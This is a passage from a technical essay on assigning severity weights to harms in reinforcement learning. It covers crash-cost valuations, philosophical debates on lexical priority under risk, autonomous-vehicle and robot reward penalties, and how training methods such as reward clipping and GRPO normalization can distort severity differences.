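These fractions are severity weights, and they imply that one death is as bad as 333 minor injuries. Because the values are in dollars, they can also be compared with property damage. According to Kelley Blue Book's *New-Vehicle Prices Trend Higher in July* (2026), the average new car in the US sold for $49,855 that month. A vehicle that minimized these costs would therefore give someone a minor injury to avoid wrecking an empty new car.

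Most car damage costs much less than that. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2024) values a crash that injures nobody at $9,500 in 2023 dollars. Such a crash involves 1.77 vehicles on average, so the value per vehicle is about $5,400. A minor injury was valued at $39,600 in the same year's dollars, about seven times the per-vehicle figure. So the weights rank property damage above injury only when the damage is unusually expensive.

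Even then, the comparison may undervalue the injury. The $42,600 covers only the loss of health. FMCSA's *Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025) adds medical bills, lost work and legal costs, which could close the gap with the price of the car. Nobody knows in advance how bad an injury will be, either. Police at a crash often record only a "possible injury", and the department values one of these at $118,000, about three times as much as a minor injury, because some turn out to be serious. The severity is just as uncertain when a vehicle must hit either a person or a parked car. If its designer based the penalty for hitting the person on the average severity of the possible injuries, the vehicle would usually hit the car instead.

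The same scale can also weigh deaths against inconvenience. *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026), a U.S. Department of Transportation training presentation, uses the example of a rail crossing where seven people have died in ten years. Separating the road from the track would prevent 0.7 deaths a year, worth $9.59 million at the presentation's value per death prevented. It would also eliminate a two-minute wait for 1,000 cars a day, worth $403,155 a year. By this arithmetic, a wait of about 48 minutes per car would be as bad as the deaths.

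### A rule that puts people first

In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry published rules for automated driving, one of which requires vehicles to accept property damage if this prevents injury to a person. The rule makes no exception for slight injuries or expensive property, so a vehicle would have to wreck the new car to spare a pedestrian a minor injury. By the American figures, losing the car is worse than the minor injury, although officials use those figures to judge roads and regulations, not to program vehicles.

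The rule is clear when the vehicle knows that someone will otherwise get hurt, but less clear about how likely an injury has to be before the vehicle must sacrifice property to prevent it. Under strict priority, any chance is enough. A vehicle would have to brake, even if braking were certain to destroy an empty new car, when swerving would damage nothing but had a one-in-a-billion chance of killing a pedestrian.

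| | Brake | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a death | 0 | 1 in a billion |
| Expected cost of deaths | $0 | $0.014 |
| Cost of property damage | $49,855 | $0 |
| Choice under strict priority | ✓ | |
| Choice under the US weights | | ✓ |

Under strict priority, a vehicle would destroy a $49,855 car to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk of death, which the department would value at 1.4 cents. If a fleet faced this choice a billion times, it would destroy about $50 trillion worth of cars, or 3.5 million times the value of a statistical life, to prevent one expected death. The vehicles would do the same if the risk were one in a trillion. Without some slack, a tiny error in its risk estimates could also lead a vehicle to destroy a car.

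The US weights also have an uncomfortable result, because the vehicle would swerve to save an empty car whenever the chance of killing the pedestrian was below 49,855/14,200,000, or about 1 in 285. Hardly anyone would want a machine to take that risk for an empty car. A designer who agrees doesn't have to adopt strict priority, though. She can multiply the weight of a death by 1,000. The vehicle would then still swerve if the chance was one in a billion, but not if it was above about 1 in 285,000.

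### Absolute rules and uncertain outcomes

Philosophers have had a similar debate about moral rules that allow no exceptions. Jackson and Smith's 2006 paper *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* describes a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier, but nobody is sure whether he is doing it on purpose. If it is absolutely wrong to kill someone who poses a threat by accident, how sure do we have to be that he means it before shooting him?

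In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) extends the problem to every theory on which one consideration outweighs any amount of another. He thinks such a theory can treat an uncertain violation in three ways.

- **Zero tolerance.** Any chance of a violation rules an action out, however much good the action would do.
- **Maximal tolerance.** Only a certain violation rules an action out. Otherwise, enough good can justify the risk.
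- **A threshold.** Only a chance above some level, such as 1 in 1,000, rules an action out.

An agent with strict priorities follows something close to zero tolerance for risk, although it can still choose the least dangerous action when every action carries some risk. Huemer objects that zero tolerance makes a theory absurdly demanding, because almost any action has some chance of violating almost any rule. Under maximal tolerance, a rule applies only when a violation is certain, so it would almost never apply.

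A threshold avoids both problems but creates another when risks add up. Suppose the household robot may not take an action with more than a 0.001 chance of injuring someone. Cooking dinner and ironing each have a 0.0008 chance, and neither makes the other more dangerous. The robot may do either chore, whether or not it does the other. But together they have a 0.0016 chance of injuring someone, so it may not do both. Huemer finds this paradoxical. He argues that if it is fine to do each of two things regardless of the other, it should be fine to do both.

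One reply is that the threshold should apply to whole sequences of actions, so the robot may iron only if it hasn't cooked. Huemer answers with the example of criminal courts, which must never knowingly punish an innocent person. Suppose the threshold is 1%, and courts convict only when the chance of innocence is below 1 in 100,000. After a million convictions just under that level, they will almost certainly have punished at least one innocent person, and on average ten. A 1% threshold for the whole sequence would forbid any such system. It's also unclear whose actions belong to the sequence. Counting everyone's makes each conviction harder to justify than the last, while counting only one's own means that a juror who has served before needs stronger evidence than a first-time juror in the same trial.

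This objection is weaker against a designer who uses a risk limit, because she tolerates a certain number of injuries over a certain period rather than claiming that injuring people is absolutely forbidden. She still has to choose the period and decide whether all her robots share one allowance, and those choices affect what each robot may do. With a yearly allowance, for example, a robot that has done many risky chores by December must be more careful than it was in January.

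Another reply is to limit the risk to each person instead of the total. The courts could then continue, because no particular innocent person is likely to go to prison. Huemer's counterexample is a soldier who must not expose any innocent person to more than a 10% risk of death and who can end a war in one of two ways. He can shoot one person who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent, or he can have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. The rule forbids the first option and allows the second, since each resident faces a risk of exactly 10%. Similarly, an automated fleet that exposed each of 80 million people to a one-in-a-million chance of death per year would meet a strict limit for every individual and still kill about 80 people a year.

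Some philosophers reply that the absolute rule covers only intended harm, and that harm as a side effect can be acceptable if the benefits are large enough. We usually know what we intend, even when we don't know what our actions will cause. Huemer answers that this leaves the problem unsolved when we intend to harm someone who might be innocent. The reply is even less useful for the household robot, because the designer is worried about accidents and the rule would allow all of them.

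Huemer's own solution is to give up absolute priority. If a violation that is certain to occur counts against an action with weight W, then a violation with probability p counts with weight pW. Expected return treats penalties the same way. In his view, rights can still matter so much that only extreme circumstances outweigh them. For a designer, this means using a large but finite weight.

His argument doesn't refute strict priority, since someone could accept that no amount of property justifies even a tiny risk to a person. But it makes the view hard to reconcile with ordinary life, in which people take such risks all the time. A designer who wants the robot to fetch groceries by car has already accepted that getting groceries justifies some risk to other people.

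### Ignoring very small risks

Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, builds on work by Chad Lee-Stronach to look for a version of priority that allows everyday risks. He begins with the simplest way to make a death worse than any number of headaches, which is to treat it as infinitely bad. Suppose a doctor can choose among three medicines that cure a fatal disease but kill the patient with probabilities of 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001. Multiplying any of these by infinity gives infinity, so all three medicines are rated equally bad. Likewise, a robot with an infinite penalty for injury would assign the same expected penalty to a reckless action and a careful one that carries a slight risk.

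A list of numbers fixes this, because the first entries for the three medicines are −0.2, −0.01 and −0.00000001, so the doctor picks the third. But the list still forbids driving to the pharmacy to get painkillers for a friend if the drive has a 1-in-100-million chance of killing someone. Smith therefore adds a cutoff below which we may ignore a risk. The method has three steps.

1. For each action, discard every outcome whose probability is below the cutoff.
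2. Rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1 again.
3. Compare the actions entry by entry, as strict priority normally does.

With a cutoff of 1 in 50 million, the drive counts as harmless, so relieving the headache justifies it. The automated vehicle would swerve to save the car, since a one-in-a-billion risk is below the cutoff. If the risk were one in a million, it would still destroy the car rather than take that risk.

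Smith treats ignoring such risks as permissible but not required. This is probably wise, because ignored risks add up over many decisions, as they do with slack. A robot that makes ten decisions per second for eight hours a day would injure about two people a year if each decision carried an injury risk just under 1 in 50 million. A designer who uses a cutoff therefore has to apply it to something longer than a single decision, which raises Huemer's questions about sequences again.

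The result can also depend on how finely the outcomes are divided. In one of Smith's examples, a pile of identical-looking painkillers contains one poisoned pill. If the pile has 100 million pills and the cutoff is 1 in 50 million, the chance of handing a friend the poisoned pill is below the cutoff, so it seems we can ignore it. But if we count each pill as a separate outcome, every outcome has a probability of 1 in 100 million, so the method discards all of them and has nothing left to compare. A vehicle could have a milder version of this problem if its model split "hits a pedestrian" into 100 outcomes by impact speed. Each might fall below the cutoff even if the total chance of hitting the pedestrian was well above it. Grouping the outcomes by severity class before applying the cutoff would help.

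Smith proposes ignoring a risk when its outcome would be abnormal, rather than when it is improbable. Picking the poisoned pill would be no more abnormal than picking any other, so on this view we can't ignore the risk of picking it. The idea is hard to use in reinforcement learning because an MDP contains probabilities but no measure of how abnormal an event is, so the designer would have to add one.

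Smith also discusses keeping a single number by letting each further minor harm count for less. If the first broken vase counts for 1, the second for 1/2, the third for 1/4 and so on, no number of vases adds up to 2. An injury with a penalty of 2 is then worse than any number of broken vases. Smith mainly objects that, with headaches, this method values one person's pain less than another's. That seems much less troubling for vases. But the method has the same weakness as the rewards for ranked driving rules. The robot would accept a 40% chance of an injury to save the first vase, because the expected penalty is 0.8 for the injury and 1 for the vase.

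### Severity and probability in automated vehicles

Designers of driving agents have to weigh harms against each other, whatever their philosophical views. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found that the simplest and most common way to include safety is a fixed penalty for any collision. This penalizes a slow bump as much as hitting a pedestrian at high speed. Some projects set different penalties for pedestrians, vehicles and fixed objects. Others calculate the damage, which is easy in a simulator but extremely difficult on a real road.

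Another approach uses the car's speed at impact, which the car can measure. One of the formulas in the review is

$$r = -x\,(v^2 + 0.5),$$

where v is the speed and x is a constant. If speed is in meters per second, a collision at 5 m/s has a penalty of 25.5x and one at 20 m/s has a penalty of 400.5x. The formula takes no account of what the car hits. Hitting a traffic cone at 20 m/s is therefore about 16 times as bad as hitting a pedestrian at 5 m/s. To reverse that order, the designer has to multiply the penalty for pedestrians by at least 16, so she needs a severity weight even though the formula already grades collisions.

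All of these penalties apply only after a collision. To discourage risky driving that doesn't end in one, some designers penalize a short time to collision, which is the number of seconds until impact if nobody changes course or speed. In one version the penalty is the inverse of that time, so it is 0.5 at two seconds and 2 at half a second. Abouelazm and colleagues recommend combining a continuous penalty for risk with a collision penalty that can depend on severity and on who or what the car hits. This covers both probability and severity, but the designer would still have to make the two penalties consistent. If the continuous penalty depends only on time, it is the same when the car is half a second from hitting a cone as when it is half a second from hitting a child.

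In 2023, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp published a planner that estimates, for each path a vehicle could take, how likely each road user is to be in a collision and how badly the collision would hurt them. It multiplies the two estimates to get that person's risk. The planner then chooses a path using five principles: keep the total risk low, give priority to the worst-off, treat people equally, consider responsibility, and stay below a maximum acceptable risk. The researchers studied its behavior in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios.

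The principles can conflict even when nobody's property is at stake. Suppose one path gives a cyclist a risk of 0.008 and the passenger none, while another gives each of them a risk of 0.005. The first path has the lower total risk, 0.008 against 0.010, but the second treats the two people equally. The designer has to decide how much each principle counts. So this planner combines weights with a limit, and even with all harm to people on one scale, the designer still has to decide how to share the risk among them. None of the five principles determines how much a small risk to the cyclist should count against a wrecked car.

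### Penalizing harm relative to an alternative

A recent proposal defines harm by comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, are mainly concerned with medicine, where a treatment that is best on average can leave some patients worse off. They count a patient as harmed if the chosen action a has a worse outcome for that patient than a reference action a′ would have had. The harm rate, HR, is the probability of this. The agent then maximizes

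$$R_t(a) = Y_t(a) - \beta\,\mathrm{HR}(X_t; a, a'),$$

where Y is the outcome, X is the patient's current state and β sets how much the harm rate counts.

The example has four patients who each receive surgery or medication at two points in time. Giving everyone surgery both times has the best total outcome, 30, but in half of the cases surgery is worse than medication would have been. Giving surgery only the first time lowers the total to 29 and halves the harm rate to one in four. The two policies differ only in the second decision, where surgery improves the average outcome by 1/4 per patient but harms half of the patients. The agent switches to medication there when β × 0.5 is greater than 0.25, so β must be above 0.5. Li and colleagues report that their method also reduced harm in larger simulations while keeping outcomes fairly high, and they applied it to data on HIV treatment.

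The harm rate is difficult to measure because no patient receives both treatments at the same moment, so the available data can't show how strongly a patient's two possible outcomes are correlated. Li and colleagues have to assume a correlation, and they recommend trying a range of values. The harm rate can depend heavily on this assumption. Suppose each treatment's outcomes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and surgery is better by 0.5 on average. Surgery then harms 36% of patients if the two outcomes are unrelated, but only 13% if their correlation is 0.9.

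The larger problem for a designer who wants to grade harms is that the harm rate counts how many outcomes are worse, not how much worse they are. Li and colleagues don't apply their method to property damage, but the household robot shows what could happen. With the earlier penalties of 2.5 for a broken vase and 25 for an injury, the robot takes A, because its expected return is 2.15 higher than B's. Suppose B is the reference action and the two possible harms are independent. A has the worse outcome whenever it breaks a vase and B wouldn't have injured anyone, which happens in 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% of chores. If β is above 4.8, the harm penalty makes A worse than B, so the robot takes a 10% chance of injuring someone to avoid a 50% chance of breaking a vase.

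If A is the reference action instead, the penalty applies to B and the robot keeps taking A. B then has a harm rate of 55%, but in most of those cases the only "harm" is that the robot finished more slowly than under A. Li and colleagues also define a harm value, which measures the average size of the loss and not just its frequency. Using it doesn't solve the problem when B is the reference. A's harm value is 0.45 × 1.5 = 0.675, so the robot switches to B when β is above 3.2. The injuries under B still count in its ordinary return, but the extra penalty applies only to A.

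## Whether agents can learn from widely spaced penalties

The guarantees for penalties apply to optimal policies, which training only approximates. In the earlier example with three severity classes and probability gaps of 0.01, the worst harm needed a penalty of about 10.2 million, although ordinary reward varied by only 10. The main experiments on deterrence used penalties a million times smaller.

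### Experiments with one class of harm

Nangue Tasse and colleagues first tested their method in a small grid world where the agent starts next to lava. The agent receives 1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 for every step, and a random action replaces its chosen move one time in four. It learned by Q-learning for 10,000 episodes, and the results are averages over 70 runs.

The researchers varied the lava penalty from 0 to 5. With small penalties, the agent ended many episodes early by entering the lava, and with large ones it took longer to learn. The penalty the agent estimated for itself balanced these two problems well. This estimate rose as the researchers increased the chance of a random move from 0 to 0.25 and then 0.5, but it stayed below 3. A severity weight of 10 on a penalty of 2 would give 20, four times the largest penalty they tested.

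The harder test used Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks from OpenAI. A robot drives across a flat surface to a goal and senses nearby obstacles with something like a laser scanner. Nangue Tasse and colleagues changed the task so that hitting a hazard ends the episode, and compared four ways of training the robot.

- **TRPO** limits how far each update can change the policy. The robot receives −1 for a collision.
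- **TRPO-Lagrangian** adds a risk limit with a multiplier that rises while the robot exceeds it.
- **CPO** tries to keep the policy within the limit at every update.
- **TRPO-Minmax** is TRPO with the learned penalty for collisions.

Each method had ten runs, with episodes of up to 1,000 steps. The two methods that use a collision limit had it set to zero. The first three methods earned the highest returns but crashed often, because they learned short, risky routes. TRPO-Minmax crashed far less and still learned to reach the goal. Its returns were lower, partly because the task rewards the robot for moving towards the goal, which favours direct routes. In a simpler task with one large hazard, random moves made little difference to TRPO-Minmax's failure rate.

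This is good evidence that a learned uniform penalty can work in a trained network, but weaker evidence that penalties work better than limits. With a limit of zero, the multiplier in TRPO-Lagrangian can never fall, so that robot was also training against a growing uniform penalty. The difference probably comes from how quickly the penalty grew and how the training method used it.

TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO also did badly in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024). Agents had to get close to the centre of a circle while spending at most 5 of 50 steps in a forbidden zone. Averaged over three runs, TRPO-Lagrangian spent between 9 and 12 steps there in all four versions of the task, and CPO exceeded the limit in three of them. Two other methods that use a limit stayed within it in all four versions, so not every such method has this weakness.

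Avoiding harm completely is harder. *SB-TRPO* (2025) argues that existing methods that learn without a model of the environment, including TRPO-Lagrangian, struggle when any violation is unacceptable. *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (2026) reports a method whose final policies had zero probability of a violation in a grid world and a simulated driving task. Two other methods often entered unsafe states in the same tasks.

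In their 2023 paper, Nangue Tasse and colleagues included only one class of harm in each experiment. Their 2026 paper presents having no new settings to tune as an advantage, but severity weights would add a setting for each class.

### When a learned penalty runs away

The agent estimates its penalty during training, in four steps.

1. It updates its record of the lowest and highest task rewards so far. Both start at 0.
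2. It updates its record of the lowest and highest state values it has estimated so far.
3. It sets the penalty to the highest value minus the lowest, or to the size of the lowest reward if that is larger.
4. If it has just entered an unsafe state, it replaces the reward with this penalty. The ordinary learning algorithm then uses the result to update the policy and the value estimates.

The last step affects the value estimates the agent uses next time. Suppose the highest value is M, and in the worst position the agent has a chance q of causing harm whatever it does. If the penalty is k, that position is worth about −qk, so the next penalty is M + qk. Repeating this brings the penalty to M/(1 − q), which is 2M if q is 0.5 and 10M if q is 0.9. A uniform penalty therefore converges as long as harm isn't certain.

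Now give the harm a severity weight w, so that the agent receives −wk when it occurs. The next penalty becomes

$$k_{next} = M + wq\,k.$$

If wq is greater than 1, the penalty never settles at a finite value, which is why it kept doubling in the earlier example, where w was 10 and q was 0.2. With the same weight and a 50% chance of harm, each round multiplies the penalty by about five. Starting from M = 1, the penalties are 1, 6, 31, 156 and 781, and the eleventh is over 12 million. If each visit moves the value estimate a tenth of the way towards the outcome, the penalty grows by about 40% per visit on average, so about five visits to the worst position produce the same fivefold growth as one round.

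This calculation applies to the published algorithm, which takes the lowest value from the same estimates that learn from the penalty. The algorithm also keeps the lowest value ever recorded, which makes the problem worse than it looks from the averages. Suppose the penalty is k, an injury has a weight of 100, and the learner moves a state's value a tenth of the way towards each outcome. One injury then lowers that state's value by about 10k, so the penalty becomes at least ten times as large, however unlikely the injury was. Later safe outcomes raise the state's value again, but they don't change the recorded minimum.

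Besides keeping separate estimates for setting the penalty, the designer could give the worst class a weight of 1 and milder classes lower weights. The product wq then stays below 1 unless harm is certain. If injuries have a weight of 1 and vases a weight of 0.01, a learned penalty of 2 for an injury means a penalty of 0.02 for breaking a vase, which may be too small to deter the robot.

Even the unweighted estimate can be too small. For the household robot it is only 1, below the threshold of 2.25. Nangue Tasse and colleagues say on their 2024 poster that it estimates the harsher of their two bounds on the Minmax penalty. An accurate estimate of that bound would be large enough, but theirs leaves out controllability. The designer therefore can't assume that the learned penalty for the mildest class is above the threshold.

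### Rare harms and noisy estimates

Suppose the penalty is 1,000 for breaking a vase and 101,000 for injuring someone. Two actions each injure someone 1% of the time, but the first breaks a vase 1% of the time and the second 2%. The first action's expected return is therefore higher by 10. To learn this from a single reward signal, the robot has to detect a difference of 10 between average returns when individual outcomes occasionally carry a penalty of 101,000.

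If the robot averages the returns from n attempts at each action, the random error in the difference between the averages is typically about

$$\frac{101{,}000 \times \sqrt{2 \times 0.01 \times 0.99}}{\sqrt{n}} \approx \frac{14{,}200}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The robot needs about two million attempts at each action to bring this error down to 10. If it counts broken vases separately, about 300 attempts bring the error down to the size of the difference in vase risk, because injuries add noise to the total reward but not to the vase count. This is a practical reason to keep a separate estimate for each class of harm, even if the designer later combines the estimates with fixed weights.

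Many agents estimate penalties less accurately than they would by averaging over all past attempts. If a learner moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new outcome, one injury lowers the estimate by 10,100. If the next attempts are safe, the estimate shrinks by a tenth each time and is within 10 of zero after 66 attempts. A 1% injury risk has an expected penalty of 1,010, but the estimate is near that value only briefly. A smaller learning rate reduces these swings but slows learning. Neural networks have a similar problem because they usually learn by reducing squared errors, so an error of 100,000 counts 100 million times as much as an error of 10.

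The size of a penalty also has no effect until the robot incurs it. If the household robot tries each action ten times, there is a 35% chance that action B never injures anyone. B's average penalty then appears to be only 1 per chore, for being slow. With a vase penalty of 2.5, A's average is 1.25 per chore if it breaks the usual five vases, so the robot would then prefer B even if the penalty for an injury were a billion.

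Rare penalties can become harder to learn from as an agent's behaviour improves. Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) call this the safety paradox in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*. As a policy becomes safer, it produces fewer violations, so the agent's estimate of which states are safe gets worse, and eventually so does the policy. The paradox matters most for the worst severity classes, because a designer usually wants those harms to be the rarest. If an injury happens on average once in 1,000 chores, the robot needs about 3,000 chores for a 95% chance of seeing one.

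Real injuries are not an acceptable source of training data, so a designer has to simulate them or penalize an earlier warning sign, such as moving fast near a person.

Results after training can also fail to show how severe the violations were during training. Eckel and colleagues point out that a limit on expected cost treats rare severe events like frequent mild ones, and they measure severity by the longest unbroken stretch of unsafe steps. In one version of their task, a method called SAC-Lagrangian ended with fewer unsafe steps per episode than TRPO-Lagrangian (3.3 against 9.4), but had longer violations during training. In the middle third of training, the longest unsafe stretches in the worst tenth of batches averaged 63% of an episode for SAC-Lagrangian and 22% for TRPO-Lagrangian.

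### Precision, clipping and rescaling

Most neural networks store numbers with 32 bits or fewer. The usual 32-bit format has about seven significant digits, so the gaps between the numbers it can store grow with their size. Between about 8.4 million and 16.8 million, the gap is 1, so adding a step reward of −0.1 to a value near −10.2 million leaves the stored value unchanged.

| Severity class | Penalty | Gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers |
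|---|---|---|
| 1 (mildest) | 1,000 | 0.00006 |
| 2 | 101,000 | 0.008 |
| 3 | 10,201,000 | 1 |
| 4 | 1,030,301,000 | 64 |

With a fourth class whose penalty follows the same rule, the gap between adjacent 32-bit numbers near that penalty is larger than the whole range of ordinary reward in the example. But this matters only for values that large. A 1% chance of the third penalty has a value of about −102,000, where the gap is still less than 0.01. For three classes, the noise from rare harms is a much bigger problem than 32-bit rounding. However, one common 16-bit format can't store magnitudes above 65,504, which excludes even the second penalty, and another has gaps of 4 near 1,000.

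Designers often shrink rewards before training to avoid large errors, but this can erase the differences between penalties. When Mnih and colleagues trained DQN on Atari games in 2013, they replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1. This let them use the same learning rate for every game, but they noted that the agent could no longer distinguish large rewards from small ones. A robot trained this way would receive −1 for both a broken vase and an injury, even if the designer had assigned the injury a much larger penalty.

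Many newer programs rescale rewards instead. Dividing every reward by the same constant changes neither the grades nor the optimal policy. A common variant divides rewards by the standard deviation of recent returns, then limits the results to between −10 and 10. Suppose an injury has a penalty of 10,000 and occurs in one episode out of 1,000, while a broken vase has a penalty of 100. The standard deviation is about 316, so the injury becomes −31.6 and the vase −0.32. The limit then reduces the injury to −10, which lowers the ratio between the two penalties from 100 to about 32. The limit shrinks the penalties for rarer injuries by a larger factor, because they lie more standard deviations from the average.

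A more recent approach changes how the network represents returns. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), Hafner and colleagues train an agent to predict the probability that the return falls near each of a series of values, which are close together near zero and exponentially further apart away from it. The agent can then represent a 1% chance of a return of −10,000 as a small probability near that value, and the training error depends on that probability instead of the size of the return. This method preserves the average return, but predicting the logarithm of the return does not. If the return in this example is otherwise 0, the average logarithm corresponds to a return of about −0.1, while the true average is −100.

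Their agent also divides returns by the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles when it updates the policy. If fewer than 5% of returns include an injury, the range mostly reflects ordinary rewards. If more than 5% do, the range can rise to about 10,000, and a task reward of 1 then counts for only 0.0001 in the policy update. An agent that often injures people would learn almost nothing about its task until it became safer, which may be what the designer wants.

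### Changing the weights during optimization

A designer can also start with similar weights and spread them out gradually. Penlington and colleagues do this in Lexicographic Descent, a method for optimizing rules in strict order. They avoid very unequal weights at the start partly because such weights make the optimizer numerically unstable and let the most important rule dominate so strongly that the others can't guide the search.

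At step k, the method minimizes

$$r_0(x) + w_1(k)\,r_1(x) + w_2(k)\,r_2(x) + \dots,$$

where r₀ measures how badly plan x breaks the most important rule, and the other terms do the same for lesser rules. The weights of the lesser rules shrink towards zero, each faster than the one before. Any two plans therefore end up in the right order eventually, but the lesser rules affect the search along the way.

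In a test problem with two rules, the first rule is satisfied along two separate lines, and the second determines which point on those lines is best. Penlington and colleagues tried 10,000 starting points with three schedules for the ratio between the weights.

| Ratio between the weights at step k | Ratio after 100 steps | Starting points that reached the best solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 to the power k | about 13,800 | 2.5% |
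| 1 + 0.1k | 11 | 73.5% |
| fourth root of k + 1 | 3.2 | 100% |

When the ratio grew quickly, the optimizer usually satisfied the first rule and then stopped making progress on the second, which had lost its influence too early. A designer who multiplies the injury penalty by ten every few training rounds could run into a similar problem, although a learning agent's errors also have other causes.

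The main test used a motion planner for a simulated car in recorded traffic. Its five rules, in order of priority, were to avoid collisions, stay on the correct carriageway, obey the speed limit, arrive on time and keep to the lane. Every tenth of a second, the car planned the next four seconds using 480 optimization steps. The ratio between the weights of neighbouring rules grew with the eighth root of the step number, so by the last step each rule counted about 2.2 times as much as the next, and the first about 22 times as much as the fifth. These weights are much closer together than strict priority would require in the worst case.

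Penlington and colleagues compared their planner with one that optimizes the rules one at a time, never increasing violations of a more important rule. The two planners tied in 117 of 150 ordinary driving scenarios. Lexicographic Descent violated each of the five rules less on average, mainly because the other planner did badly in a few scenarios, including two in which it left the road and stopped.

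The second comparison used 15 variants of a scenario in which another car cuts in and brakes to join a traffic jam. Lexicographic Descent moved into the free lane in 14 variants and was preferable in 13. The other planner stayed behind the traffic every time. But Lexicographic Descent violated the collision rule more on average (0.0038 against 0.000056). The rule includes keeping a safe distance, so a violation isn't necessarily a crash. The researchers ignored differences of up to 0.001 per rule in comparing the planners, so at least three quarters of Lexicographic Descent's total violation of the collision rule must have come from the two variants where it wasn't preferable. In one of them, the other car pushed it onto the shoulder. A designer who cares most about the worst harms should examine those two failures as well as the 13 successes.

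The comparison didn't include a fixed weighted sum with the same final ratios, so the benefit of changing the weights gradually remains unclear. A planner also has an advantage over a learning agent because it can calculate how each small change to its plan affects every rule. A learning agent has to estimate these effects from experience, and it may have very little experience of rare harms.

### Penalties that rise near a limit

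A penalty can also grow with the amount of harm and not with training time. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, propose this for agents with risk limits. If x is roughly the amount by which the policy's cost exceeds its limit, the penalty is

$$\eta x \;\text{ if } x \ge 0, \qquad \eta\,\alpha\left(e^{x/\alpha}-1\right) \;\text{ if } x < 0,$$

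where η sets the overall strength and α sets how far the effect reaches below the limit.

Below the limit, x is negative and so is the penalty, so it acts as a small bonus. The agent is therefore rewarded for being safer than required, which doesn't happen with an ordinary risk limit. When harm is α below the limit, the incentive to reduce it further is 37% as strong as at the limit, and at 5α below it is less than 1% as strong. Because the bonus can't exceed ηα, the agent has little reason to give up its task for extra safety.

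The researchers tested the method in three sets of simulated robot tasks, with a cost limit of 25 in the main comparisons. Its overall violations were the lowest in two sets and slightly higher than the best method's in the third. In two running tasks, reducing α from 0.5 to 0.1 increased the reward but led to frequent violations. Raising α above 0.5 brought little further improvement.

The formula uses the same η for every class of harm, and the proof requires η to be at least as large as the largest Lagrange multiplier. If preventing injuries needs a multiplier of 10,000 and protecting vases needs one of 2, the penalty for breaking vases also gets a strength of 10,000. Both limits still hold, but the agent may become far too careful around vases while it is learning. A designer could use a different η for each class, but would then have to choose weights again, although each weight only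 has to be large enough.

### Severity labels for language models

Developers of language models grade harms too, since an answer that insults someone is less serious than one that helps with a bombing. The *PKU-SafeRLHF* dataset, published by Ji and colleagues in 2024, contains about 265,000 pairs of questions and answers, with labels for 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity, and about 167,000 comparisons between answers. The researchers used the data to train a moderation model that takes severity into account and to make language models safer through reinforcement learning.

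Three levels give an order but no severity weights, and comparisons don't supply the weights either. A reward model, which scores answers during training, usually learns from people's choices between two answers. Training adjusts the scores so that the difference between them matches the log-odds of those choices. If 90% of people consider one answer more harmful, the difference is ln 9, or about 2.2. If 99.9% do, it is about 6.9, whether that answer is ten times as harmful as the other or ten thousand times as harmful.

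Even if the designer sets the penalties herself, training may not preserve them. GRPO, the method that *TAP* studied, scores each attempt at a task by taking its reward, subtracting the average for a group of attempts, and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a model makes eight attempts, with a penalty of 10 for a mild harm, 1,000 for a severe one, and a reward of 0 otherwise.

| Harms among the eight attempts | Score of a harmless attempt | Score of the mild harm | Score of the severe harm |
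|---|---|---|---|
| one mild | 0.38 | −2.65 | – |
| one severe | 0.38 | – | −2.65 |
| one of each | 0.38 | 0.35 | −2.65 |

When only one attempt in a group causes harm, the severity of the harm doesn't affect that attempt's score. When both harms occur in the same group, the mild one gets a positive score, so training makes it more likely. Dividing by a constant instead of the group's standard deviation would keep the severe penalty 100 times as large as the mild one. But the average in the group with both harms would still be −126, so the mild harm would still score above zero. To prevent that, the designer could score each class of harm separately before combining the results.
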